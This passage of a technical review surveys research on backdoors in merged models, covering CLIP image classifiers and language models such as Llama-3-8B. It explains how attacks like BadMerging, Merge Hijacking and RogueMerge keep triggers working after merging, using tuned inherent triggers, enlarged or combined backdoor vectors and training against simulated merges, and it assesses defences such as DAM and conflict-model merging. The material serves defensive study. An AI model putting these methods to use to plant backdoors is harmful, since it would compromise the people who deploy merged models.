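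The measure is also strict. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the exact target sequence, so a reply with a slightly wrong address scored zero. Behaviour that didn't require exact wording lost less in the merge. When they used the same plain fine-tuning to make a model comply with harmful requests without any trigger, the merged models gave unsafe answers to 39.9% of unfamiliar jailbreak prompts, averaged over the four methods, compared with 27.0% for clean merges. This modest effect remained even though the merge included a model trained for safety.

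### Backdoors that persisted and spread

In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report a much less reassuring result with CLIP. They merged models for six image tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), land use in satellite images (EuroSAT), satellite scenes (RESISC45), car models (Cars) and textures (DTD). In most tests, two of the six models had backdoors.

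In backdoor succession, the merged model keeps the backdoor on the task for which the attacker implanted it. On EuroSAT, for example, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% before merging and still 100% after simple averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. In backdoor transfer, triggers become more effective on a task whose own model was clean. On SVHN, the ASR rose from 36.2% for the clean model to 73.2% for a simple average that included the backdoored RESISC45 and EuroSAT models.

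Yang and colleagues compare each merge with the separate models they built it from. They don't report the ASR of a merge of six clean models, which would show how much the merging itself contributes. But they repeated the merge with backdoors in different pairs of models, and those results can serve as a substitute. The table gives each task's ASR (%) under simple averaging, first when its own model had a backdoor and then when only models for other tasks did.

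| Task | Clean model, not merged | Merge, own model backdoored | Merges, only other models backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 | 42.1 | 86.2 | 15.7 and 18.6 |
| Cars | 2.4 | 50.5 | 1.2 and 1.4 |
| DTD | 22.8 | 73.6 | 23.6 and 26.1 |
| MNIST | 20.8 | 68.5 | 36.1 and 60.9 |
| SVHN | 36.2 | 92.9 | 73.2 and 89.4 |
| EuroSAT | 24.4 | 100.0 | 83.5 and 85.6 |

Succession is clear on RESISC45, Cars and DTD, where the ASR was about 50 to 70 points higher when the task's own model had a backdoor than when only other models did. The 100% ASR on EuroSAT is weaker evidence, because the ASR was already around 85% when the EuroSAT model was clean.

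Transfer appeared on only three tasks, MNIST, SVHN and EuroSAT, each with ten classes. Part of it probably comes from the accuracy lost in merging. Simple averaging cut accuracy on clean SVHN images from 96.3% to 66.0%, and with ten classes, a wrong answer is often the attacker's target by chance. Five other merging methods kept that accuracy above 91%, and their ASR on SVHN was between 38.2% and 45.7%, only 2 to 10 points above the clean model's. EuroSAT's ASR was also nearly the same whichever other pair of models had backdoors, which suggests that the merge caused it rather than any particular attacker.

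The two digit tasks look more like real transfer. The ASR on MNIST (handwritten digits) was 36.1% when the backdoors were in the two satellite models and 60.9% when one of them was in the SVHN (house numbers) model. The ASR on SVHN rose from 73.2% to 89.4% when one of the backdoors was in the MNIST model. Accuracy on the two tasks barely differed between these merges, so extra errors cannot explain the rise. Yang and colleagues suggest that models for different tasks share a region of parameters, and that a backdoor in this region affects every task that uses it. Two digit models plausibly have more in common than a digit model and a satellite model.

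The choice of merging method mattered more than it did for the text classifiers. On RESISC45, TIES left the backdoor at 98.8% and simple averaging left it at 86.2%, whereas Fisher merging reduced it to 24.5%, below the clean model's 42.1%. Model size also mattered, and in a larger version of CLIP, simple averaging left the RESISC45 backdoor at 59.9%. A version of AdaMerging that picks a separate coefficient for each layer using unlabelled test images reduced it to 2.0%, about the same as a clean model, but EuroSAT's backdoor stayed at 50.8% in the same merge.

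### Fingerprints that owners want to keep

Some developers fine-tune their own models to give a particular reply to a secret question, so that they can later recognise copies of them. Such an ownership fingerprint works much like a backdoor with a harmless payload, and the developers have good reason to check whether it survives merging.

The loss depends on the kind of fingerprint and on the fingerprinted model's share of the merge. In the *MergePrint* (2024) experiments, all the earlier types of fingerprint nearly disappeared once the fingerprinted model made up half of the merge or less. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a newer type that lasted better. The paper tested it by putting 1,024 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B and merging that model with its instruction-following version. More than 60% of the fingerprints still worked when the fingerprinted model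 had a weight of at least 0.5. The paper did not test lower weights, on the grounds that they would make the merged model less useful.

A survival rate of 60% at half weight or more falls within the 35% to 66% that Arora and colleagues measured with one clean partner. It doesn't show that a fingerprint or backdoor would survive a merge of six models. The fingerprints in *MergePrint* did survive an equal merge of six, but they had been optimised for merging.

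### Why the results differ

The attackers' share of the merge varied widely between experiments. In the merge of six text classifiers, each backdoor came from one parent in six. In most of the tests by Yang and colleagues, two or four of the six models had backdoors made by the same method. When they backdoored only the texture model, AdaMerging lowered its ASR from 98.9% to 31.3%, fairly close to the clean model's 22.8%. They accept that ordinary merging can weaken a backdoor in this setting, but note that the ASR on EuroSAT rose from 24.4% to 56.6% in the same merge.

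Adding clean models trained on the attacker's task also lowers ASR substantially. For each task with a backdoored model, Yang and colleagues added a clean model for the same task, as in same-task merging, and averaged all the models. With two backdoored models, this reduced the mean ASR over all six tasks from 53.8% to 29.5%. With four, it fell from 68.9% to 33.6%. Clean models on their own had a mean ASR of 24.8%, so the added models removed most of the excess over that level. Mean accuracy also rose, from 71.5% to 83.8% with two backdoored models.

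Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) isolate this effect in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* by merging pairs of language models that classify the emotion in a text. In the first pair, one model had learned both the task and a backdoor, and the other had learned only the task, from a tenth of the clean data. The merge cut the ASR from 72% to 8%. In the second pair, one model had learned only from clean data and the other from backdoor data. The merged model still had an ASR of 83% and 92% accuracy on ordinary texts.

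The backdoor survived in the second pair even though the clean model there was stronger, having trained on all the clean data. In the first pair both parents had the skill, so merging weakened only the backdoor, whereas in the second each behaviour came from one parent, so merging weakened both about equally. Chen and colleagues conclude that a backdoor behaves like any other skill in a merge. Their result also means that two parents are too few to establish a general rule about whether merging removes backdoors, because the outcome depends on what each parent learned.

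BadNets nearly vanished from CLIP merges while the backdoors of Yang and colleagues did not, probably because they use different kinds of trigger. The BadNets trigger is an arbitrary pattern that has no special effect on the base model, so it works only through the weight changes that the attacker adds, and these shrink in the merge. Yang and colleagues used TrojViT, an attack on vision transformers, the type of network that CLIP uses for images. TrojViT tunes its trigger patches against the model to make them more effective.

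Tuned patches can fool a model that has no backdoor. On RESISC45, which has 45 classes, the clean model was 95% accurate on ordinary pictures but put 42% of triggered pictures in the attacker's class. Chance errors would account for only a percent or two. Pawlak and colleagues cite earlier work on inherent triggers, which are patterns that exploit a weakness already present in the pre-trained model. Merging dilutes each parent's changes but keeps the base weights at full strength, so adding more parents does not reduce the part of an attack that relies on a weakness in those weights.

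## How do some backdoors survive merging?

A merge scales down whatever the attacker added to the weights, so a backdoor that relies entirely on those additions usually fails. Attackers can get around this by choosing a trigger that already causes errors in the base model, whose weights stay at full strength in every merge. They can also train the backdoor to keep working after a merge scales it down and mixes it with weights they have never seen. BadMerging, the first attack designed for merging, uses both methods.

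### Why a trigger can hold at every coefficient

Take a merge of several models and vary only the attacker's merging coefficient $\lambda$:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}(\lambda) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i \neq \text{adv}} \lambda_i \tau_i + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{adv}}.$$

Here $\tau_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's task vector, and the sum covers the other contributors' task vectors. At $\lambda = 1$, the merged model responds to a triggered image much as the attacker's own model would, because nobody trained the other task vectors to react to the trigger. At $\lambda = 0$, nothing of the attacker's model is left. An ordinary backdoor works only near $\lambda = 1$, while most merging methods use coefficients much closer to 0.

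Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a trigger that would also work at 0. BadMerging uses an inherent trigger, a pattern that the attacker tunes until the untampered base model puts pictures containing it into the attacker's class. The attacker uses the base model as a substitute for the other parent models, which they cannot see. Merges that contained only the other contributors' models put 96% to 98% of triggered test images into the attacker's class.

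A trigger that works at coefficients 0 and 1 will usually work in between, because an image's features move fairly steadily as the coefficient changes. CLIP compares those features with a text vector for each class name and picks the class with the largest inner product. The features that lead to any one class therefore fill a region with flat sides, and a straight line between two points in that region never leaves it. A triggered image that is in the attacker's class at both ends can leave it in between only if its features take a bent path. Some images do leave, such as the one that was in the attacker's class at 0 and 1 but not at 0.3. Zhang and colleagues attribute these exceptions to a curved class boundary, but a bent path seems more likely given how CLIP scores classes.

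To handle the exceptions, the attacker uses feature interpolation. During training, the attacker mixes the features that the base model and the backdoored model compute for the same triggered image, and penalises any mixture that isn't classified as the target class. The mixtures imitate merges with many different coefficients, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the victim will pick. Feature interpolation helped most on the largest CLIP model that Zhang and colleagues tested, where it kept the attack success rate (ASR) at around 90%. Ordinary backdoor training did poorly on that model, even with the tuned trigger.

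### What each half contributes

To separate the two halves, Zhang and colleagues merged six image models. The attacker supplied the model for CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the other five covered cars, scenes, land use, traffic signs and pets. Among the merging methods, RegMean chooses its coefficients to keep the merged model's internal activity close to that of the models being merged. Surgery adds a small correction module to an AdaMerging merge. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

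| Attack | Not merged | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned trigger, clean training | 0.5 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 42.2 | 23.2 | 11.5 |
| Untuned trigger, interpolation training | 100 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| Both | 100 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 |

Chance errors explain almost none of this, since a clean merge put at most 0.3% of triggered images in the attacker's class. Average accuracy over the six tasks did not reveal the backdoors. It was between 75% and 84%, depending on the merging method, and the backdoored merges stayed within 0.2 points of the clean ones.

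Ordinary training on CIFAR100 evidently removes most of the weakness that the tuned trigger exploits. The trigger worked on 96% of images in a task-arithmetic merge of the five other models, on 18% once a clean CIFAR100 model was added at a coefficient of 0.3, and on 0.5% in that CIFAR100 model alone. The attacker's training prevents this repair in the CIFAR100 model, the only parent that would otherwise provide it. TIES and RegMean left the tuned trigger stronger than task arithmetic did, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to those merges staying closer to the base model.

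The invented scores from earlier show why a tuned trigger and backdoor training can succeed together when each fails alone. Suppose the base model gives the correct label a lead of 1 point and fine-tuning adds another point at full strength, so the lead is $1 + \lambda$. The tuned trigger gives the attacker's label 1.2 points through the base model, and backdoor training adds $4\lambda$. The table gives the attacker's net score, and the attack succeeds when that score is positive.

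| Coefficient | Tuned trigger only | Backdoor training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

At 0.3, each half falls just short of the threshold, but together they easily exceed it. Measured results under task arithmetic follow this pattern. The halves reached 18% and 22% separately and 98% together, far more than the sum of the two.

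### Attacking a task that somebody else contributed

BadMerging can also target a class that the attacker's own model was not meant to recognise. This works because people who fine-tune CLIP for merging normally leave its text encoder unchanged. The text encoder turns class names into vectors, so the vector for "stop sign" is the same in every contributor's model. An attacker who uploads a CIFAR100 model can push triggered images towards that vector using only the class name and a few example pictures.

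Zhang and colleagues tried this with one class from each of the five clean tasks. The ASR was 89% to 96% for a particular car model and 93% to 99% for stop signs, depending on the merging method. It was at least 98% for a cat breed, a type of room and forests in satellite images. The car and traffic-sign tasks contain many similar classes, which makes it harder to get an image classified as the target class. The attack did not depend on the other classes in the task. When the same car model appeared in four made-up tasks alongside random classes, the ASR stayed between 96% and 98%.

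Inherent triggers were weaker here before any backdoor training. Without the attacker's model, the tuned trigger fooled the merged model on 49% to 64% of images, compared with 96% to 98% when the target was the attacker's own task. These merges already included a clean model for the target task, which had repaired part of the weakness. Adding the attacker's model raised the ASR to about 90% or more.

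A simpler version of the attack only pushed triggered images as close as possible to the target class name. It lowered the merged model's average accuracy by 3.4 points, which made the attack easier to notice. Comparing the target with a large set of unrelated class names during training nearly eliminated this drop. One uploaded model can also carry several backdoors for different classes, and the average attack success rate fell only from 98.8% with five backdoors to 96.5% with fifteen.

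### Adding more models

BadMerging became slightly less effective as the number of merged models grew. With task arithmetic, the attack success rate on the attacker's own task was 100% for two merged models, 99.9% for four, 98.1% for six and 92.5% for eight. For the car model, it fell from 97.2% with two models to 93.8% with eight.

These merges barely test dilution, because the attacker's coefficient stayed at 0.3. The decline therefore comes from interference between the task vectors. Simple averaging of models for the same task is a harder test, because each added model shrinks the attacker's share. Zhang and colleagues report that the ASR also declined in this test but stayed above 90%, while the ASR of the ordinary attacks quickly dropped to zero.

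Pawlak and colleagues got a much lower figure in the same kind of merge. When they averaged one BadMerging model with nine clean CIFAR100 models, the ASR was 27%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. It was 84% on ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. The choice of target class may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues tested three unrelated CIFAR100 targets, an aquarium fish, a bear and an orchid. Pawlak and colleagues averaged over beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales, which look alike and so may be harder to separate. But those five targets gave an ASR of 99.9% when the clean models were trained on other tasks. The nine clean CIFAR100 models must have caused most of the drop, because each had learned the task that repairs the weakness.

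### Inherent and injected triggers

Pawlak and colleagues call a trigger injected if it is a fixed pattern, such as a white square, that has no particular effect on the base model and so works only through the attacker's weight changes. An inherent trigger gets part of its effect from the base model. The attacker has full access to that model because everyone in the merge must start from the same public weights.

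When they merged only clean models, the injected triggers had no effect, but the inherent ones still fooled the merged model. Adding more clean models for different tasks did not weaken the inherent triggers, but adding more for the same task did, which again suggests that learning the task repairs the flaw.

So some of what looks like a surviving backdoor is a weakness in the base model that did not pass through the merge. An attacker who relies on this weakness may not need to contribute a model when the merged tasks are unrelated. Comparing weights is also less informative, because the flaw is in the base model and not in the changes made to it.

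Inherent triggers also make different attackers' backdoors more alike. Backdoor vectors from separately trained BadMerging models had cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72, higher than the 0.54 to 0.56 between ordinary task vectors for the same task. For BadNets, which uses injected triggers, the similarity was 0.39 to 0.47. All the BadMerging attackers exploit the same base model, so their training probably pushes the weights in similar directions.

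In the earlier experiments by Arora and colleagues, merging five backdoored text classifiers with different triggers diluted the backdoors. Pawlak and colleagues found the opposite with CLIP. Adding a second attacker's backdoor vector raised the success rate of the first, even when the two triggers were in different corners of the image. The effect was weaker when the attackers had different target classes or tasks. A BadNets vector strengthened a BadMerging backdoor, but not the other way round. Combining several untrusted models may therefore protect less if their contributors used inherent triggers.

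### Combining several backdoors into one

An attacker can also use merging before uploading anything. Pawlak and colleagues computed several backdoor vectors for the same attack and kept only the weights that all of them changed in the same direction. They added up these changes to get one "sparse" backdoor vector and put it into a single model. The table compares the ASR, in per cent, of one ordinary backdoor vector with that of a combination of five, when the other parents are clean models for the same task.

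| Attack | Merge | CIFAR100, single | CIFAR100, combined | ImageNet100, single | ImageNet100, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1 of 10, coefficient 0.1 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 0.3 | 29.5 |
| BadMerging | 1 of 10, coefficient 0.1 | 27.3 | 97.2 | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| BadNets | 1 of 6, coefficient 0.2 | 0.3 | 100.0 | 0.4 | 100.0 |
| BadMerging | 1 of 6, coefficient 0.2 | 34.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |

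The backdoor survived merging best when the attack kept only the weights that changed consistently across the five BadMerging vectors. On CIFAR100, with one backdoored model among the ten merged, this gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.2%. An equally large random selection of weights gave 35.9%, and simply averaging the vectors gave 27.6%.

Some of the gain probably comes from the size of the combined vector. Changes that agree in direction add up, while those that disagree partly cancel, so the combined vector should be much longer at the weights it keeps. The dilution formula implies that a longer backdoor vector needs more clean parents to weaken it to the same level. Choosing consistent weights also removes accidental differences between training runs, which would add length without helping the attack.

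The combined BadNets backdoor, which gets no help from the base model, went from 12.2% on CIFAR100 and 29.5% on ImageNet100 to 100% on both when the coefficient rose from 0.1 to 0.2. A backdoor can therefore survive without an inherent trigger, although having one helps a lot when the attacker's share is small. At a coefficient of 0.1, the BadNets results had a standard deviation of more than 10 points on both datasets.

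The method reduced accuracy by about 0.1 points or less with one bad model in ten, and by about half a point for BadNets with one in six. In a merge of models for six different tasks, where the combined BadNets backdoor also reached 100%, average accuracy fell by about 1.3 points. Someone with no clean merge to compare against would be unlikely to notice that drop. Pawlak and colleagues leave open whether the method works on language models.

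### Enlarging the backdoor in language models

The image attacks do not carry over directly to language models, which have no fixed set of class vectors to target. The first attempts relied mainly on making the backdoor vector larger. LoBAM, a 2024 attack on image models designed for attackers who use low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), adds an enlarged backdoor vector to a clean model.

*Merge Hijacking* applied LoBAM to three language models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. With a moderate enlargement, the ASR after merging was below 1% on Llama-3-8B but between 72% and 88% on Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. With a larger enlargement, it was 100% on all three models, but the attacker's Llama model got every ordinary question in its advertised task wrong before merging. That task has only two possible answers, so guessing would have done far better, and nobody who tested such a model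 would put it in a merge.

In the Merge Hijacking attack, the attacker tries to enlarge the backdoor without ruining the model. They derive the backdoor vector from several tasks, none shared with the clean models in the merge, so that it isn't tied to any single task. They then discard part of the vector, enlarge the rest, and train the model for the task they want to advertise.

In the main test, the attacker's model detected paraphrases. The victim merged it with two clean models, one that decided whether a passage answers a question and one that spotted hate speech in tweets. The attack success rate (ASR) was how often a triggered input produced a fixed reply unrelated to any of the three tasks. With task arithmetic, the ASR was 100% on all three tasks and all three language models. With three other merging methods, including DARE, it was between 89% and 97%. Backdoors from plain training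 had an ASR of 0% in all these merges.

The merged Llama model lost little accuracy. With task arithmetic, it scored 74.4% on paraphrases, compared with 77.8% for a clean merge, and was within a point of the clean merge on the other two tasks. The attack success rate stayed at 100% in merges of two to six models. It was still high when the attacker's model had a weight of 0.2 but fell at lower weights.

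Enlarging the vector contributed most to the attack's success, but enlarging it too much reduced accuracy. Without enlargement, the ASR was 0% on paraphrases but already 100% on the other two tasks, a difference that is hard to explain. With the largest factor tested, accuracy on the question-answering task dropped from 84.6% to 69.8%. Discarding part of the vector also mattered, since the ASR was about a third without that step.

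The attack also worked on harder tasks when the target was still a short fixed reply. After a mathematics model was merged with a programming model, the ASR was 97% on mathematics problems and 93% on programming problems. It fell to between 77% and 81% after merging with two mathematics models published by other people. Most of the other results come from clean models that the researchers trained themselves, so this lower range is probably a better guide to what an attacker could expect from strangers' models.

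The paper's results for a merge with two malicious contributors are not reliable. The six success rates it reports are identical to six accuracy figures from a separate test of a defence, which looks like a copying error.

### Training against simulated merges

RogueMerge (2026), which has the same first author as BadMerging, argues that a backdoor vector computed in isolation is too fragile for generated text, where small errors add up from token to token. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the attacker's model on simulated merges instead.

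Each simulated merge shrinks the attacker's task vector by a random coefficient, then adds a disturbance of limited size to represent the other models. The disturbance points in whichever direction harms the backdoor most. The attacker's model learns to give the target reply despite this disturbance and to answer ordinary prompts well under the same conditions.

Choosing the worst direction matters because a random change would almost never affect the backdoor. In a model with billions of weights, such a change is nearly orthogonal to the few directions that do, just as clean task vectors are. Zhang and colleagues checked this with another of their attacks, which makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. When they trained with random disturbances, the attack's success rate stayed below 30%, compared with 78% in their main results.

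The limited size is based on the assumption that other people's task vectors interfere only weakly with the attack. This assumption follows from the near-zero cosine similarities between task vectors and attack vectors, and it seems reasonable for merges of unrelated skills. A model trained specifically to resist the attacker's behaviour could interfere more strongly, though Zhang and colleagues argue that preparing for the worst case helps there too.

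The main RogueMerge experiment used the four-model Llama-3-8B merge in which an ordinary backdoor's success rate had dropped to 0%. With all four main merging methods, RogueMerge's success rate was 100% on prompts like those in the attacker's training data and between 99% and 100% on prompts from the other contributors' tasks. With two further methods, including DARE, it was at least 96%.

The backdoored merges were also slightly better at their ordinary tasks than clean merges, averaging 129% to 132% of the base model's scores, compared with 121% to 127% for the clean merges. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the clean examples in the simulated merges, which teach the attacker's model to combine well with others. Victims usually check whether a merge performs well, and that check would therefore favour the backdoored merge.

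### Why two papers disagree about Merge Hijacking

Zhang and colleagues also tested Merge Hijacking as a rival attack, and its backdoor scored 0% after every merge. The Merge Hijacking paper reports 100% on the same base model, Llama-3-8B, with one of the same merging methods. The attacker's coefficient was close to a third in both cases, so it doesn't explain the gap.

The target reply may explain part of the difference between the *Merge Hijacking* and RogueMerge results. In *Merge Hijacking*, the merged model mostly had to replace a one-word label with a short fixed reply. In the RogueMerge tests, it had to produce an exact web address in response to varied prompts, including mathematics problems and medical questions. A longer reply has more tokens that can go wrong, and in the *Merge Hijacking* experiments the ASR fell as the target reply got longer. The researchers attribute this to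 the short answers in the training data, which teach the merged model to stop early. Whatever the cause, a score of 100% on short replies is weak evidence that the backdoor would work with long ones.

A second possible cause is the re-implementation. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Merge Hijacking with a backdoor vector from one additional task, whereas the original used four. In the original paper, even one task gave an ASR of about 87%, so using fewer tasks cannot alone account for 0%. The rebuilt version also learned its advertised task from 20,000 examples instead of 500, and that much training could have overwritten or outweighed a backdoor vector sized for the smaller set-up. Zhang and colleagues kept the original settings and say that tuning them for each attack helped only marginally.

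Results for rival attacks deserve caution because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than someone else's. For example, *Merge Hijacking* reports an ASR of 0% for BadMerging on language models, but its version of BadMerging omitted trigger tuning, which is half of that attack. That version scored 0% even before merging, so there was no working backdoor for the merge to remove. In the RogueMerge comparison, LoBAM had an average ASR of 22.5% on familiar prompts and 51.9% on unfamiliar ones. On its advertised task, the attacker's LoBAM model achieved 71% of the base model's score, while a clean fine-tuned model achieved 226%.

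Merge Hijacking probably survives merges when the reply is short and the models resemble those in its own experiments. The RogueMerge result is good evidence that the attack does not survive in general, but weaker evidence that it would fail if someone adapted it to the new setting. RogueMerge has the stronger results for generated text, though these too come only from the people who designed it.

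### Where RogueMerge weakens

Zhang and colleagues tested RogueMerge only with attacker coefficients between 0.25 and 0.4. They argue that people rarely use values as low as 0.1, because a model with so small a share would contribute little of its skill. That is plausible when the merged models have different skills, but not when many models with the same skill are averaged. In an average of ten such models, each gets a coefficient of 0.1, and the skill survives because all of them have it. Pawlak and colleagues found that this kind of average was also the hardest setting for BadMerging. The RogueMerge results therefore don't show whether the backdoor would survive an average of ten same-task models.

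The clean models' coefficients also affect how well a backdoor survives. With the attacker's coefficient held fixed, the backdoor's success rate stayed at about 99% when the clean models had coefficients of up to 0.4. It fell to 85.5% when their coefficients were between 0.4 and 0.5, but the merged model also became somewhat worse at its ordinary tasks.

The choice of base model made a larger difference. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the backdoor worked on 73% of familiar prompts and 89% of unfamiliar ones. On the newer Qwen3 it worked on 79% of all prompts, and on IBM's Granite-3.3-8B it worked on every prompt. The Qwen results are high enough to be dangerous, but well below the 99% on Llama-3-8B highlighted in the main comparison.

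All these attacks assume that the attacker knows which base model the victim will use. Zhang and colleagues tested a slightly wrong guess. They trained the backdoored model from the original Llama-3-8B, but fine-tuned the clean models from a version pre-trained on additional text. After a task-arithmetic merge, the backdoor's success rate was 84.3%, down from 99.3% with matching bases.

A separate attack that makes the merged model comply with harmful requests without any trigger did not suffer from the mismatch, with success rates of 71.5% and 69.8% respectively. Zhang and colleagues explain that a backdoor that must produce an exact reply is more sensitive to changes in the weights. A victim who starts from a modified base model therefore gets only modest protection, at least when it is still close to the original. The test covered one mismatched base and one merging method, so it doesn't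 show how quickly the backdoor would fade with bases that differ more.

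## Can whoever merges the models remove or detect the backdoor?

The person merging the models, whom researchers call the defender, chooses the parent models, the merging coefficients and what to do with the merged weights afterwards. They usually don't know the trigger and may not know whether there is a backdoor. Even so, a defender can remove most of an ordinary backdoor, sometimes just by averaging in more models for the same task. Backdoors built to survive merging are much harder to remove. Some defences nearly eliminated them, but researchers have reported results for those defences only on image models. In language models, the measures that researchers tried either left much of the backdoor in place or made the merged model less capable.

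### Subtracting a backdoor vector

Adding a backdoor vector to a model installs the backdoor, so subtracting the same vector should remove it. But a defender who does not know which parent model is backdoored cannot compute the attacker's vector. Pawlak and colleagues use a substitute. The defender picks any image dataset and fine-tunes one model on it normally and another with a simple backdoor trigger, such as a white square. Subtracting the first model's weights from the second's gives a backdoor vector, which the defender then subtracts from the merge. This requires some training but no knowledge of the attacker's trigger, target class or data. The method relies on backdoors resembling one another. Adding a vector for a fixed-pattern trigger strengthens BadMerging, so subtracting it should weaken the attack.

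The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for models made by averaging one backdoored model with nine clean models for the same task. In the combined attack, the attacker merges five backdoor vectors into one before uploading anything.

| Attack | Dataset | No defence | White-square vector subtracted | BadNets vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | CIFAR100 | 27.3 | 20.7 | 16.6 |
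| BadMerging | ImageNet100 | 84.0 | 66.8 | 65.3 |
| Combined BadMerging | CIFAR100 | 97.2 | 94.7 | 89.2 |
| Combined BadMerging | ImageNet100 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

The defence lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, but it gave little protection. On CIFAR100, attack success fell by less than the standard deviation of the undefended result, which was 12 points. The drop on ImageNet100 is more convincing, but the model still assigned two out of three triggered images to the attacker's class. The defence had little effect on the combined attack.

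This is partly because the BadMerging and BadNets vectors point in somewhat different directions. Their cosine similarity was 0.50 on CIFAR100 and 0.67 on ImageNet100. Subtracting the best multiple of one vector from another leaves $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the second vector's length, where $c$ is their cosine similarity. Even with the best multiple, a defender would leave about 86% of the length of the attacker's vector on CIFAR100 and about 75% on ImageNet100.

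Subtraction works much better for a defender who has examples of the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues, who removed nearly all of a backdoor from CLIP models in this way, call their version TBAR, short for trigger removal by backdoor arithmetic. If $\theta_b$ stands for the backdoored model's weights and $\theta_{b+t}$ for its weights after further fine-tuning on triggered examples, the defender estimates the backdoor's direction and subtracts a multiple of it:

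$$\hat{\tau}_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad \hat{\theta}_c = \theta_b - \alpha\,\hat{\tau}_t.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much to remove. TBAR needs triggered examples, which somebody who has just downloaded a few parent models doesn't have, so it is of little use for routine merging. It could be useful after an incident, when users have reported the inputs that trigger the backdoor and the defender wants to repair the model without starting again.

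### Resetting the weights that a simulated trigger relies on

A defender without examples can try to imitate the trigger. Yang and colleagues, who found backdoors persisting and spreading in merges of six image models, built this idea into the merge itself. Their method, defence-aware merging (DAM), repeats three steps:

1. It chooses merging coefficients that make the merged model as certain as possible about unlabelled images from each task.
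2. For each task, it searches for a single disturbance that misleads the merged model when added to any image. In a backdoored model, such a disturbance tends to produce the same internal features as the real trigger, which is not the case in a clean model.
3. It adjusts two masks over the weights. One marks the weights where the tasks interfere with one another, and the other marks those that are most sensitive to the simulated trigger. Marked weights go back to their values in the base model.

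To use DAM, the defender needs the base model and some unlabelled images for every task, but no information about the attack. The table compares DAM with other ways of merging the same six models. The backdoors are ordinary ones made with TrojViT, and the figures are percentages averaged over all six tasks. SAU is an existing defence that retrains a finished model on images altered to fool it, and it needs labelled data.

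| Method | ASR, two backdoored models | Accuracy | ASR, four backdoored models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 53.8 | 71.5 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| AdaMerging, separate coefficients per layer | 37.1 | 85.5 | 40.7 | 85.6 |
| SAU after merging | 37.1 | 85.7 | 39.5 | 86.0 |
| DAM | 35.8 | 85.2 | 36.1 | 85.9 |
| Separate clean models | 24.8 | 91.2 | 24.8 | 91.2 |

Most of the improvement over simple averaging comes from choosing better coefficients, which AdaMerging does even though it was not designed for security. DAM lowers the ASR by a further 1.3 points with two backdoored models and 4.6 points with four. SAU gave almost no further improvement. The results also varied by dataset, which the averages don't show. With two backdoored models, DAM reduced the ASR on satellite scenes (RESISC45) to 43%, about the same as a clean model's 42%, but the ASR on land use images (EuroSAT)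 was still 86%, compared with 24% for a clean model.

DAM did best when the defender also had a clean model for each backdoored task. In those merges, the attack success rate was 24.5% with two backdoored models, compared with 29.5% under simple averaging, and 27.1% with four, compared with 33.6%. These rates are roughly those of the separate clean models, so the backdoors had almost no measurable effect left.

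The only test of DAM on a backdoor that survives merging is hard to interpret. Adding BadMerging to the attack raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 35.8% to 36.4% with two backdoored models, and from 36.1% to 37.1% with four. With rises this small, BadMerging probably didn't add a strong backdoor to a task that had been safe. But there is no figure for BadMerging in the same merges without DAM, so it is unclear how much of this is due to DAM.

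### Merging in a model trained against the backdoor

If merging with a clean model dilutes a backdoor, a defender can train a clean model for that purpose, as in *Lethe*. Chen and colleagues, in their 2024 work on information conflicts, call this a conflict model and train it on a tenth of the clean task data. They also add text to each prompt, either to contradict the backdoored answer or to explain the input's keywords. *Lethe* calls the same approach knowledge dilution and takes its explanations from a dictionary database. It appears to be a later version of the same work, since its figures for rival defences on one of the models match the earlier ones. The two should therefore count as one body of evidence.

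Nearly all of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR) comes from the merge. Against CBA, an attack that needs several trigger words at once, the ASR of a Llama-2 emotion classifier was 100%. The added text alone reduced it to 97%, the merge alone to 12.5%, and both together to 11.3%, with accuracy unchanged at 91%. Fine-tuning the model on clean data left the ASR at 100%. In the paper's tables, the merge alone left an ASR of at most 13% across 40 combinations of model, attack and dataset, but the paper's text gives 16% for one case where the table gives 5%.

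Some of these low figures are misleading. On film reviews, a GPT-2 model attacked with a weight-editing method called ROME had an ASR of 0.7% after the merge, but it classified only 60% of ordinary reviews correctly, and guessing would get about half. With accuracy that low, the model was probably avoiding the attacker's label for nearly every input. Its accuracy was already 58% before the merge, so the attack had caused the problem.

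An attacker who knows about this defence can prepare for it, for example by training their own conflict model and subtracting it in advance. Chen and colleagues tried this with CBA, and their defence still reduced the ASR to between 9% and 15% on four language models. But CBA and the other seven attacks in these experiments were designed for a single model, so the results may not apply to backdoors built to survive merging. RogueMerge worked on nearly every prompt at coefficients of 0.25 to 0.4, and an equal merge with one conflict model would leave it at 0.5. Halving the backdoor's weight would therefore not be enough. The conflict model would have to counteract the backdoor actively, and the experiments don't show whether it can.

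### A defence that held against merge-surviving backdoors

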